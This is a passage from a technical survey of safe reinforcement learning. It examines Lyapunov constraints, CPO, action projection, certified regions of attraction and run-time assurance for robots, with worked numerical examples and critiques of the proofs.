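The guarantee holds at every state, but the bound L(s) may be far above the limit. With a constant ε, L(s) is the baseline's cost value plus the unused budget, so in the example with γ = 0.9, a state where the baseline's expected future cost is 15 has a bound of 19.

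The guarantee is on expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. By contrast, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every state the system enters to satisfy a fixed constraint, both during and after learning, and the learner cannot avoid a violation by stopping just before an unsafe state.

L also doesn't depend on the cost the robot has already incurred. A robot that has used 9 of its 10 units faces the same condition as one in the same state that has used none. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which is about learning from recorded data, adds the remaining budget to the state and updates it after every step, so the choice of action can depend on how much is left.

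The proof assumes a known model, because the learner must calculate the exact average of L at the next state. Neural-network versions have to estimate L and this average. If errors let a policy break the condition by up to η at each state, the same Bellman argument gives J_C(π) ≤ L(s_0) + η/(1−γ). According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), deep reinforcement learning typically cannot guarantee that the learner never runs an infeasible policy during training.

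Methods with guarantees for an unknown model instead usually combine an optimistic estimate of reward with a pessimistic estimate of safety, according to *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025). Early in learning, the pessimistic estimate may rule out every policy, so these methods usually start from a strictly safe policy, as *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does.

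*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version for learners that start without a safe policy. The learner first spends a set number of episodes trying policies, with no safe policy to fall back on. It then uses a random draw from those policies as its safe policy, and reduces its estimate of that policy's safety margin to allow for sampling error.

### Backward value functions and a barrier

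Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, criticise the Lyapunov approach because its theory needs a baseline close to the optimal policy, it solves a linear programme at every iteration, and its practical versions use a heuristic constant in place of the full solution. The optimality theorem does need a near-optimal baseline, but feasibility needs only a feasible one. The heuristic constant also gives a valid Lyapunov function, so it doesn't weaken the safety guarantee when the model is known. In the stumbling example, it worked better than the full solution.

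Their alternative uses a backward value function, which estimates the cost that the robot has incurred on average by the time it reaches a state. The condition at each state is

cost so far + expected future cost − current cost ≤ d

The current cost is subtracted because both of the other terms include it. If a robot reaches a state where the average cost so far is 3, the expected cost from there on is 5 and the current cost is 1, the left side is 3 + 5 − 1 = 7. The learner can estimate both values from ordinary trajectories and doesn't have to construct L.

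Satija and colleagues proved that each update preserves feasibility if the action probabilities at every state change by at most

(d − J_C(π_k)) / (2C_max T²)

in total variation, where T is the length of an episode. For 100 steps, a largest cost of 1 and an unused budget of 4, this is 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. So small a change can use at most half the unused budget whatever the new policy does, by the same kind of calculation as before. The backward value function is therefore not what makes the theorem hold. The permitted change also shrinks to zero at the limit, so this method can stall too.

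The condition may also have no solution at some states. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy meets its limit on average but has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten. If a state occurs only in those episodes and the cost there is unavoidable, the left side of the condition is 100 whatever the robot does. A Lyapunov function avoids this because L may exceed d at states other than the start. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their final policy may be suboptimal and leave the size of the loss to future work.

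Kushwaha and Biron warn that the set of allowed policies in Lyapunov methods for CMDPs can be empty or numerically fragile. This cannot happen in the exact method if the starting policy is feasible, because the set always includes the baseline policy. The problem arises when the learner works with estimates.

Sikchi and colleagues keep the Lyapunov condition but replace the hard constraint with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the rise in expected cost at a state approaches ε. At the baseline, the penalty's slope is proportional to 1/ε, so it becomes ten times as steep if the unused budget falls to a tenth of its earlier value. As a result, the policy tends to turn away from further cost before it reaches the limit. The barrier needs a baseline strictly below the limit, because at ε = 0 it has no finite value even for an unchanged policy.

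## Lyapunov constraints with neural networks, and their relation to CPO

The Lyapunov guarantee holds when the learner can check the condition at every state. In Chow and colleagues' planning tests, a robot crossed a grid of 625 squares, so each update required solving 625 small linear programmes. The office robot in their later work has a state of 68 continuous measurements, so there are infinitely many states and constraints. With continuous actions, each constraint also contains an integral over all possible actions. Neural-network versions have to approximate the condition, and one approximation leads to the constraint that CPO uses.

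### From every state to a sample of states

For tasks with many states but few actions, Chow and colleagues solve the linear programme only at the states in a sampled batch, then train a policy network to imitate the solutions (policy distillation). The learner also needs a network that predicts future cost. Because episodes in these tasks are undiscounted and eventually end, it needs another network that predicts how many steps remain. The constraint allows slack ε for each remaining step, so an action that lengthens the episode uses up some of the slack.

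This doesn't work for continuous actions, because the linear programme would have one unknown for every possible action. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) offers two solutions, which first appeared in the 2019 preprint *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. Parameter projection (θ-projection) restricts each change to the policy network's parameters. Action projection (a-projection) leaves those changes unrestricted and corrects each action just before the robot takes it. Both work with PPO and with DDPG, which reuses old data. The parameter versions are called SPPO and SDDPG, and the action versions SPPO-a and SDDPG-a.

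*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles per-state constraints differently, using a network that outputs a Lagrange multiplier for each state. Its constraint is also stricter, because a safety measure must stay within its limit at every time step.

### How parameter projection leads to CPO

Let x be the change in the policy network's parameters, as in CPO's update. Let b_s be the gradient, at state s, of the new policy's average cost advantage over the baseline. For a small change, the Lyapunov condition with a constant ε becomes

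b_sᵀx ≤ ε at every state s

A constant ε raises L by the same amount everywhere, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and the learner only has to estimate the baseline's cost values.

A single constraint on the largest b_sᵀx would be equivalent to the whole list of constraints. Chow and colleagues didn't use it because a maximum isn't differentiable and can make training unstable. They instead took the average over states that the baseline visits, and compared this to TRPO, which replaces the largest KL divergence with an average.

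CPO's cost gradient b is the average of b_s over the baseline's discounted state distribution, divided by 1−γ. The constant slack is ε = (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_B)). Averaging both sides of the condition gives

(1−γ) bᵀx ≤ (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_B))

Dividing by 1−γ and writing c for J_C(π_B) − d leaves

c + bᵀx ≤ 0

This is CPO's linearised cost constraint. CPO without its line search is therefore a special case of parameter projection. Chow and colleagues used SPPO to represent CPO in their tests.

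The two methods still control the size of the step differently. CPO sets a hard limit δ on the KL divergence, while parameter projection subtracts a penalty, (β/2)xᵀHx, from the predicted reward. The solution has the same form as CPO's, with β in place of λ:

x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/β, where ν = max(0, (r + βc)/s)

In the earlier two-parameter CPO example, with c = −0.05, setting β to 5.16 gives the same step as CPO, (0.05, 0.194). Setting β to 2 gives (0.05, 0.5), whose KL divergence is about six times the trust region's limit. SPPO adjusts β during training to control the divergence.

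SDDPG's reuse of old data weakens its link to CPO. The derivation averages over states that the current baseline policy visits, but the replay buffer also contains states that earlier policies visited. Chow and colleagues say this mismatch makes the cost limit harder to meet. Their pseudo-code for parameter projection also ends by correcting individual actions, a step that is not in the derivation or in CPO.

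### What averaging gives up

A policy that meets the condition at every state also meets it on average, but the reverse isn't true. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, a limit of 10 and a baseline cost return of 6, the Lyapunov test allows an average cost advantage of at most 0.4 at each state. A proposed policy has an average cost advantage of 1.0 at one state and zero everywhere else.

If 10% of the baseline's discounted visits are to that state, CPO estimates the new cost return as

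6 + 10 × 0.10 × 1.0 = 7

The update passes CPO's test and fails the Lyapunov test. Which test is right depends on where the new policy goes. If it still makes 10% of its visits to that state, its true cost return is 7 and the Lyapunov test was too strict. If the share of visits rises to 60%, the performance difference identity gives

6 + 10 × 0.60 × 1.0 = 12

The policy then exceeds the limit, so the Lyapunov test correctly rejected it. CPO's estimate is 7 in both cases because it uses how often the baseline policy visits each state.

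The policy exceeds the cost limit when more than 40% of its visits are to the costly state. The Lyapunov test doesn't depend on this share.

CPO's trust region is meant to prevent such shifts in where the policy goes. At γ = 0.9, the proof of CPO's bound shows that the total shift in visits is at most 18 times the average total variation distance between the policies. This total counts both gains and losses, which are equal, so one state's share of visits can rise by at most half of it. With δ = 0.01, the share could rise from 10% to 74%, so the trust region doesn't rule out the jump to 60%. With δ = 0.002, the share could reach only 38%, which would keep the cost return below 10.

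After averaging, the exact feasibility guarantee no longer applies, and only CPO's bound on the overshoot remains. In this example, with δ = 0.01, that bound allows a cost return of 22.7. Averaging still allows risk to be traded between states, which the delivery robot needed.

### Projecting each action

Action projection keeps a separate condition for each state but checks it only when the robot gets there. The policy network proposes an action a₀, and a final layer of the network replaces it with the closest action that meets a linearised Lyapunov condition. If a_B is the baseline's action in the same state, the layer solves

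minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to gᵀ(a − a_B) ≤ ε

Here g is the gradient of the expected future cost with respect to the action, calculated at a_B. Setting the gradient of the Lagrangian to zero gives a = a₀ − λg. If a₀ breaks the condition, λ must be just large enough to bring the predicted rise in cost down to ε. The solution is

a = a₀ − λg, where λ = max(0, gᵀ(a₀ − a_B) − ε)/(gᵀg)

Suppose that an action has two components, with a_B = (0.5, 0), a₀ = (1.1, 0.4), g = (2, 1) and ε = 0.4. The proposed action has a predicted rise in cost of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6, which exceeds ε by 1.2. Since gᵀg = 5, λ is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24 and the corrected action is (0.62, 0.16). Its predicted rise is 0.4, which equals ε.

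*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* has a plus sign before λg, but the published version has a minus sign. In this example, a plus sign would give (1.58, 0.64) and a predicted rise of 2.8, so the correction would make the action more dangerous.

The published version also adds a setting η, which pulls the action towards the baseline:

a = (1−η)a₀ + ηa_B − λg, where λ = max(0, (1−η)gᵀ(a₀ − a_B) − ε)/(gᵀg)

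With η = 0.8, the mixture in the example is (0.62, 0.08). Its predicted rise is 0.32, so it needs no further correction.

The layer is differentiable almost everywhere, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train the whole network end to end and the policy can adapt to the corrections. CPO's line search and conjugate gradient steps don't allow this. Chow and colleagues found that action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. With several cost limits, the formula no longer applies in general, and the layer has to solve a small quadratic programme for each action. The derivation is for deterministic policies, but Chow and colleagues also used it for random policies with fixed variance. They left policies with learned variance to future work.

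### How approximation weakens the proof

The proof assumes that the Lyapunov condition holds exactly, and its guarantee is useful only if errors are small. Violating the condition by 0.2 at every state raises the bound on the cost return by 2 at γ = 0.9 and by 20 at γ = 0.99. Learned costs, linearisation and distillation can each cause errors of this size.

Suppose the cost network estimates that the baseline's cost return is 6, but the true value is 8. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 10, the learner sets ε to 0.4 when it should be 0.2. A policy that uses all of this slack can have a cost return of 12. Errors in the estimated cost of individual actions can also make a dangerous action look safe. The learner has the least data on actions that the baseline rarely takes, and a new policy may try these actions.

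Linearisation assumes that cost rises in a straight line as the action moves away from a_B. Suppose the true rise in the action example also includes five times the squared distance from a_B. The corrected action is 0.2 away, so the true rise is 0.6 instead of 0.4. If the same happened at every state, a baseline with a cost return of 6 could lead to a policy with a cost return of 12.

The error can be much larger in directions where the predicted rise is zero. An action that differs from a_B by (1, −2) has a predicted rise of 2 − 2 = 0, so the layer without η doesn't change it, even though its true rise would be 25. The linearised condition doesn't limit the distance from the baseline, which is a good reason to include η.

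Distillation causes a similar problem for methods with few actions. Suppose the linear programme's solution uses all the slack at a state, and the policy network's action probabilities differ from it by 0.02 in total variation. If the expected costs of the actions span a range of 10, the network can violate the condition by up to 0.2. The network has no solution to copy at states outside the batch. Chow and colleagues suggest moving only part of the way from the old policy to the new one. The condition is linear in the action probabilities, so moving halfway uses at most half the slack and leaves the rest to absorb errors.

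The preprint and published versions of the work on continuous actions describe its safety differently. The abstract of the preprint, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, says that the learner must act only through "safe policies", while the published abstract says "near-safe policies". The preprint does say that its claim of safety throughout training ignores errors from function approximation. The published version says that, because of these errors, its algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee", and that the same is true of CPO and PCPO.

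Both versions recommend two safeguards:

- If a policy exceeds the limit, the learner takes steps that only lower the cost. Unlike CPO's recovery step, these follow the plain cost gradient with their own learning rate. A high rate brings the policy back quickly but may make it too cautious.
- The learner can aim below the true limit. With a limit of 10 and a baseline cost return of 6, aiming for 9 reduces ε from 0.4 to 0.3. The policy then stays within the true limit if the error at each state is at most 0.1.

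Neither safeguard restores the proof, because the size of the errors is unknown. *ProSh* (2025) similarly points out that these Lyapunov guarantees depend on accurate cost estimates, local linearisation and a well-behaved backup policy. Its method restricts the actions available to the learner, and its bound during training depends only on the error in the backup policy's cost estimates, which the learner would still have to bound.

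### Uncertainty estimates and a trust region

Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, tried to detect when the cost estimates were unreliable. They worried that neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, and that complex tasks may not come with a feasible starting policy. Their method trains several networks on different resamples of the data and makes repeated predictions with some of each network's units randomly switched off. It uses the spread of these predictions to estimate the probability of a violation, then chooses the action that appears safest. A Transformer gives the learner a memory of earlier observations.

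This improved both performance and safety in grid tasks with fixed and moving obstacles. However, the estimated probability isn't a proven bound. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the method treats the situation as familiar.

Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, put a Lyapunov constraint inside a trust region. They designed the method for teams of machines, such as drones that each choose a server to use and a speed to fly at. For each cost, L is the estimated future cost plus a small slack, and the stated condition is

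E[L(s′)] − L(s) ≤ −α(L(s) − d) at every state s

With d = 10 and α = 0.1, a state with L = 15 must lead to states where L averages at most 14.5. A state with L = 6 may lead to states where L averages as much as 6.4.

Unlike Chow and colleagues' condition, this one leaves out the current cost and the discount factor, so it can be impossible to meet. Suppose a drone cannot avoid a cost of 20 two steps from now. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted cost is 16.2 now and 18 at the next step. L therefore rises whatever the drone does, although the condition requires it to fall.

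The algorithm requires the average cost advantage over visited states to be at most (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_k)), instead of enforcing the condition at every state. This is the same constraint as in CPO, and it no longer includes α. The drones update their policies one at a time, each accounting for the earlier updates. In the pseudo-code, a policy that exceeds any limit always triggers a recovery step, unlike in CPO.

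The theorem in *TRIDENT* bounds the cost regret (total violation) over K updates by a term of order at most (1/α)√(K/(1−γ)). Four times as many updates would double this bound, and the average violation per update would tend to zero as K grows.

The proof assumes that an ordinary update exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to δ, and that a recovery step removes at least a fraction α of any existing excess. The total excess is then at most proportional to Kδ/α, apart from the contribution of the initial violation. Making δ proportional to 1/√K gives the stated rate.

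The proof doesn't adequately support either assumption. The recovery step follows the cost gradient at a fixed learning rate, which doesn't ensure that the excess falls by a share α. The proof infers this decrease from the condition at every state, but the algorithm doesn't enforce that condition. CPO's theorem bounds the overshoot by a multiple of √δ, not δ. With √δ and the same trust region, the total could grow as K^(3/4), which is slower than K but faster than the theorem states. The proof of the reward guarantee uses a different trust region, with δ proportional to 1/K, so the two halves of the theorem, as written, aren't proved for the same trust region.

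All the experiments used δ = 0.01. A fixed value can suit a run of one planned length, but the theorem requires a smaller value for a longer run. If δ stays the same, the bound on total violation grows in proportion to the number of updates. Meng and colleagues report that a √K curve fits the violations in their runs well, but the fit doesn't test how violations change when longer runs use a smaller δ.

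The measured violations were low. In a simulation of four drones providing computing services, over ten random seeds, the violation rates for energy and coverage added up to 1.4%. The total was 5.9% for MACPO, a multi-agent version of CPO, and 31% for MADDPG, which has no safety constraint. Meng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Total violation rate |
|---|---|
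| Full method | 1.4% |
| Without the recovery step | 3.9% |
| Without the trust region | 7.5% |
| Lagrangian penalty instead of the Lyapunov constraint | 8.3% |

The trust region and the recovery step therefore both helped. The last row compares a Lagrangian penalty with what is effectively CPO's average constraint. No version enforced the Lyapunov condition separately at each state, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so would reduce violations further.

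## Lyapunov functions that keep a physical system inside a certified region

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost at every state and still let a robot fall occasionally. The stability form of a Lyapunov function concerns where the system can go and involves no expected cost or cost limit. If its conditions hold, they certify a region of attraction around a chosen target, such as standing upright.

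### Downhill at every step

Measure the state x from the target, so that the target is x = 0, and let f(x, a) be the state that follows when the system takes action a. In the stability form, a Lyapunov function v is smooth, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a policy π that picks one action in each state, the condition is

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

at every state, other than the target, where v(x) ≤ c. The states with v(x) ≤ c form a level set, V(c). From any of them, the next state has a lower value of v, so it is also in V(c), and the same holds for every later step. If the dynamics are continuous, v cannot level off above zero, so the system approaches the target. V(c) is therefore a region of attraction. For mechanical systems, total energy is often a good choice of v.

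The cost form allows a state to lead to a much worse one if this happens rarely enough to keep the average low, whereas a single step that raises v violates the stability form. But the stability condition only keeps the system from leaving the region. If V(c) contains a wall, the robot may still hit it on the way back to the target, so engineers must choose c small enough to exclude such hazards.

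Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto were the first to use Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Their learner switches between several controllers that are already safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues objected that it is unclear how to find such controllers.

### Certifying a region from an uncertain model

Checking the condition requires f, which engineers rarely know exactly. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) showed how to certify a region for one fixed policy by experimenting only inside the region already certified. The 2017 method from Berkenkamp and colleagues also improves the policy.

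It splits the dynamics into two parts, f = h + g, where h is a known model from physics and g is its unknown error. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, estimates g from measurements. For each state and action it gives a prediction μ of the next state and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and larger elsewhere. The method assumes that the true next state is within βσ of the prediction. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, then v at the next state is at most

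U(x, a) = v(μ(x, a)) + L_v β σ(x, a)

The learner keeps the lowest value of U found so far, so a state and action that have passed a safety test cannot fail it later.

No computer can check infinitely many states, so the method uses a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point in V(c), the test is

U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − (L_v L_f (1 + L_π) + L_v) τ

The last term is a margin for the states between grid points. Moving the state by τ changes the policy's action by at most L_π τ. The next state then moves by at most L_f (1 + L_π) τ, so v there changes by at most L_v L_f (1 + L_π) τ. The value v(x) changes by at most L_v τ. The method certifies the largest level set in which every grid point passes.

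A constructed example shows what limits the certified region. A system's deviation x from its target grows by 20% per step unless a motor corrects it, so the next state is 1.2x + a. The policy applies a = −0.5x, but the motor cannot push harder than 0.3. At x = 1 the motor is at its limit and the next state is 0.9. Beyond x = 1.5 the motor is too weak and the deviation grows. The theorem requires a smooth function, but this example uses v(x) = |x| to keep the arithmetic short, which gives a margin of 2.8τ. The example also assumes that the model's predictions are correct and that its error bar βσ is the same everywhere.

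| Error bar βσ | Grid distance τ | Largest certified deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.44 |
| True region of attraction | | 1.50 |

More data shrink the error bar, and more computation shrinks the grid distance.

The test also fails very close to the target. With an error bar of 0.05 and τ = 0.01, the deviation has to shrink by more than 0.078 in one step, which is impossible to certify below x = 0.26. More data would lower this threshold but not remove it, because v(x) is smaller than the margin at the states nearest the target. For these states, the method relies on an initial policy that is already stable there and counts that policy's actions as passing the test.

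### Gathering data without leaving the region

The learner improves its model by trying actions that the policy would not choose. It may try action a in state x if x is in V(c) and U(x, a) ≤ c, so that the next state is also in V(c). Among the allowed state-action pairs, it picks the one with the widest confidence interval for v at the next state. The current policy drives the system to the chosen state, where the learner tries the action and measures the result. The learner then updates the model, policy and region together.

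These trial actions don't have to lower v. In the example, suppose the certified region extends to 1.1 and the error bar is 0.05. At x = 0.9, the learner can try a = −0.05. This raises the deviation to 1.03, with an upper bound of 1.08, and the policy can bring it back down. The learner can't try a = 0.05, because the upper bound would be 1.18, which exceeds 1.1.

The full theorem rests on several assumptions:

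- The dynamics are deterministic, and the learner can observe the whole state. The prior model, its error and every policy considered have known limits on how fast they change.
- The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that stabilises the system in some small set around the target.
- The model error g has a known bound B on its norm, which measures both its size and its roughness relative to the chosen Gaussian process. Measurement noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ.
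- The learner can reach the states that it wants to measure.

The interval width is β = B + 4ρ√(I + 1 + ln(1/p)), where I is the most information that the measurements could provide about g, and p is the accepted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − p, in every round of learning, the certified region lies inside the current policy's true region of attraction and no trial action takes the system out of that true region. By the same theorem, after a finite number of measurements, the learner will have explored at least as much as an idealised learner that can measure v at the next state to within a chosen accuracy.

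The 2017 formula for β gives a much narrower interval than the 2016 one. With B = 1, ρ = 0.1, I = 5, p = 0.05 and 50 measurements, the interval that Berkenkamp and colleagues used in 2016 extends about 700 standard deviations to each side, while the newer one extends 2.2. The newer interval's width still depends heavily on B, which measurements alone cannot establish. An engineer who could only justify B = 10 would get an interval extending 11 standard deviations to each side, and a much smaller certified region.

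### The pendulum test

The theoretical algorithm looks for the policy with the largest certifiable region, but finding that policy is too hard computationally. The practical version uses gradient descent to lower the sum of the policy's long-term cost and a penalty on the decrease condition, with the penalty's multiplier fixed at 1. It then calculates the resulting policy's certified region. A poor update can shrink the region, but the learner can return to the previous policy, so safety doesn't depend on the penalty working. This version loses the guarantee about how much the learner will explore.

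Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The prior model was linear, assumed too low a mass and ignored friction. The optimal policy for this model pushed too weakly and had only a small region of attraction. The learner replaced that policy with a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and still inside the true region of attraction. The new policy was much better at returning the pendulum to upright, and the pendulum had never fallen during learning.

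For this test, the researchers replaced the theoretical β with 2 because the theoretical intervals were too conservative for efficient learning. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than at all states together. A normally distributed error stays within two standard deviations about 95% of the time. On a grid of 1,000 states, about 50 intervals could therefore be wrong on average, and one wrong interval can be enough to certify a region that the system can leave. The system didn't fall in this experiment, which is encouraging, but the theorem's joint probability doesn't apply to it.

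### When a value function can serve as v

Finding a Lyapunov function is often difficult, so the pendulum experiment took its candidate from reinforcement learning itself. Let r be a cost that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and let v(x) be the total future cost under the policy. Without discounting,

v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(f(x, π(x)))

Each step lowers v by the cost of that step. The total future cost is a valid candidate Lyapunov function wherever it is finite and smooth.

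With a discount factor γ, the value at the next state is (v(x) − r)/γ, which is lower than v(x) only if r > (1 − γ)v(x). Suppose γ = 0.99 and a pendulum is upright but swinging fast, so its current cost r is only 0.3 but v(x) is 50. The next value is 49.7/0.99 ≈ 50.2, which is higher. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proof of stability for discounted problems, but it holds only for an optimal controller and a discount factor close enough to 1.

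The pendulum experiment used discounted costs, so its candidate Lyapunov function v was not automatically valid. But if the confidence intervals are correct, any state where v rises fails the grid test, so a bad candidate leads to a smaller certified region instead of a false certificate.

### Certificates for finished controllers

According to Kushwaha and Biron, research on Lyapunov and barrier methods has shifted since 2017 from model-based to model-free methods. They list as an open problem whether learned certificates remain valid under approximation and on unfamiliar data. Several methods from 2026 avoid much of this problem by starting from a known model, but they certify the final controller and don't protect the system while it gathers data.

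*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, using networks whose rate of change has a built-in limit. Its verifier divides the state space into boxes and calculates the lowest value a condition could take in each. It splits only the boxes that fail, so it doesn't need a uniformly fine grid.

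Bounds on curvature make this verification much faster. Suppose a quantity must stay positive, equals 0.5 at the centre of a one-dimensional box, and can change by at most 2 per unit. If the box extends 0.3 to each side, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, so the box fails. With the additional information that the slope at the centre is 0.4 and changes by at most 3 per unit, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 − ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 0.245, so the box passes.

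On an inverted pendulum, the certified region covered 72% to 75% of the state space considered, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller and 29% for an earlier neural method. The method allows for disturbances, so it guarantees only that the system ends up near the target. Checking the decrease condition took under a second for the pendulum, which has two state variables, but 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. Wei and colleagues note that their method cannot certify an unknown system. It can work with an imperfect model if given a rigorous bound on the model's error, for example from a Gaussian process, but the certificate is only as reliable as that bound.

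If random disturbances have no upper limit, no one can guarantee that the system will never leave a region. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) certifies a probability instead. It uses a nonnegative function V that is at most 1 where the system starts, is at least m in the unsafe region, and decreases on average everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe region. The probability that V ever reaches m is then at most 1/m, so with probability at least 1 − 1/m (95% for m = 20), the system reaches the goal without entering the unsafe region.

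The usual approach trains a network on sampled states and verifies it afterwards. Kong and colleagues put the verification into the training loss. They divide the state space into cells, calculate the worst possible violation in each cell, and train the network to reduce the sum. If the sum reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. The method can train the controller at the same time, and it worked for systems with up to five dimensions. A sampling method extends to at least ten dimensions, but its guarantee holds only with high confidence and excludes a small part of the state space. Both methods assume known dynamics.

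Han and colleagues try to certify stability without a model. They run a policy M times for T steps each, and check a single average over all the steps:

average of [ L(s_{t+1}) − L(s_t) + α₃ D(s_t) ] ≤ −ε

Here D is the squared distance from the target, capped at D_max, and L is a learned function that is at most α₂D. In the long run, a condition on one average can replace a condition at every state. Once the distribution of states stops changing, so does the average of L, and the average in the condition can then be zero or less only if the average distance is zero.

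The theorem is meant to extend this to finite data, with a probability of stability that approaches 1 as M and T grow, but its conditions as stated appear impossible to meet. The changes in L along each run sum to its last value minus its first, so the average can never be below −α₂D_max/T. To allow for stopping after T steps, ε must be at least 2D_max(α₂ + α₃)/T^(1−κ), where κ is between 0 and 1, and this is always larger than α₂D_max/T. With α₂ = D_max = 1, α₃ = 0.1, κ = 0.5 and T = 1,000, the average cannot fall below −0.001, but ε must be at least 0.07.

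The associated learning algorithm stabilised a simulated cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) better than its baseline. But its data come from running the policy, so an unstable policy would have to fail before the instability appeared in the data.

### Filters and overrides

A certificate can also correct individual actions, as in the action projection of Chow and colleagues. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, add a learned correction to a classical controller for robot arms. The correction is learned by an actor-critic, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of its long-term value. A third network represents a Lyapunov function v, which is positive by construction and must shrink at a rate of at least αv. Because a robot arm's motion depends linearly on its joint torques τ,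 this condition takes the form bᵀτ ≤ k. A filter can then replace any unsafe torque with the closest safe one, using the same formula as action projection.

Where b is zero, no torque can affect v, and the filter works only if v already falls fast enough. The filter also needs an accurate model of the arm. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate that the slope of v can reach about 600 in the region they consider, so a model error of 0.01 could change the rate at which v falls by up to 6.

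On a two-joint arm, the method reduced tracking error by 41% with ordinary friction and by 24% with strong friction. The filter enforces the condition on the deployed controller. During training, the method uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit only the average violation over past data, so data gathering doesn't have the same protection.

Run-time assurance acts during training. A monitor predicts the result of each action, and a backup controller takes over if the prediction is unsafe. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026) compared this approach with a Lagrangian penalty based on the same prediction. The learner chose an action and how long to hold it, and earned more reward for longer intervals. If the predicted tilt exceeded a threshold, run-time assurance switched to a standard linear controller at the shortest interval, while the Lagrangian version only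 added a penalty.

The table gives averages over three random seeds. A violation is a time step when the tilt exceeds 8.6° for the pendulum, 12° for the cart-pole, or 9.6° for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane. The intervals and the first violation column come from the best policy saved during training.

| System | Average interval: override / Lagrangian | Lagrangian violations, best policy | Lagrangian violations, final policy |
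|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s / 0.304 s | 8% | 43% |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s / 0.149 s | 0% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 0.281 s / 0.188 s | 35% | 59% |

The pendulum's 43% has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across seeds, so the outcome varied widely between runs. The low figure for the cart-pole's final policy is misleading because an episode ends as soon as the tilt passes 12°. Many episodes ended early and so contributed few violating steps.

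Haroon and colleagues list zero violations for the override and describe this as true by construction, but their proof shows only that the backup controller never raises v in a linearised model, as long as its commands stay within the motor's limits. The real dynamics are not linear, and the tilt can grow briefly even while v falls, as they acknowledge in an appendix. The violation rates also come from 100 test episodes per seed after training, so they don't show how often either version exceeded the threshold during training.

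The override also helped the learner. Without it, the pendulum's average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds, and the quadrotor drifted about three times as far from its target position. The override still worked when the model had some error. When the cart-pole's real mass was 30% below the assumed value, the backup took over on 14% of steps and the system remained stable.

The advantage over the Lagrangian version disappeared on a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables. Neither version had any violations, and the average intervals were almost the same, at 0.302 seconds with the override and about 0.311 with the penalty. The proof doesn't apply to the quadrotor, because the backup controller is unstable in the linearised model even at the shortest interval. This test also used a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, which Haroon and colleagues credit with keeping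 the Lagrangian policy away from the threshold. The large gaps on the smaller systems may therefore depend partly on the learning algorithm used there.

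## Tests by the methods' own authors, in simulation and on a robot

CPO and the Lyapunov methods for cost limits lose their exact guarantees once the learner uses neural networks and sampled data, so the claim that they keep training safe depends on experiments. The methods' inventors ran the first of these experiments between 2017 and 2020, and all the training results they reported came from simulation.

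### CPO against a Lagrangian baseline

Achiam and colleagues designed two kinds of task. In Circle, a robot earns the most reward by running around a large circle, but each step outside a strip through the middle incurs a cost of 1. For the humanoid, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 2.5 to each side of the centre. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages the robot from leaving the strip. In Gather, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The team trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks and a humanoid on Circle only, with five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the others.

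In Humanoid-Circle, the limit of 10 allows the robot to spend about 5% of its discounted time outside the strip. Point-Gather has a limit of 0.1, or about one bomb in every ten episodes. Even a policy that meets this limit exactly hits more than 300 bombs per training update, because each update uses at least 3,300 episodes.

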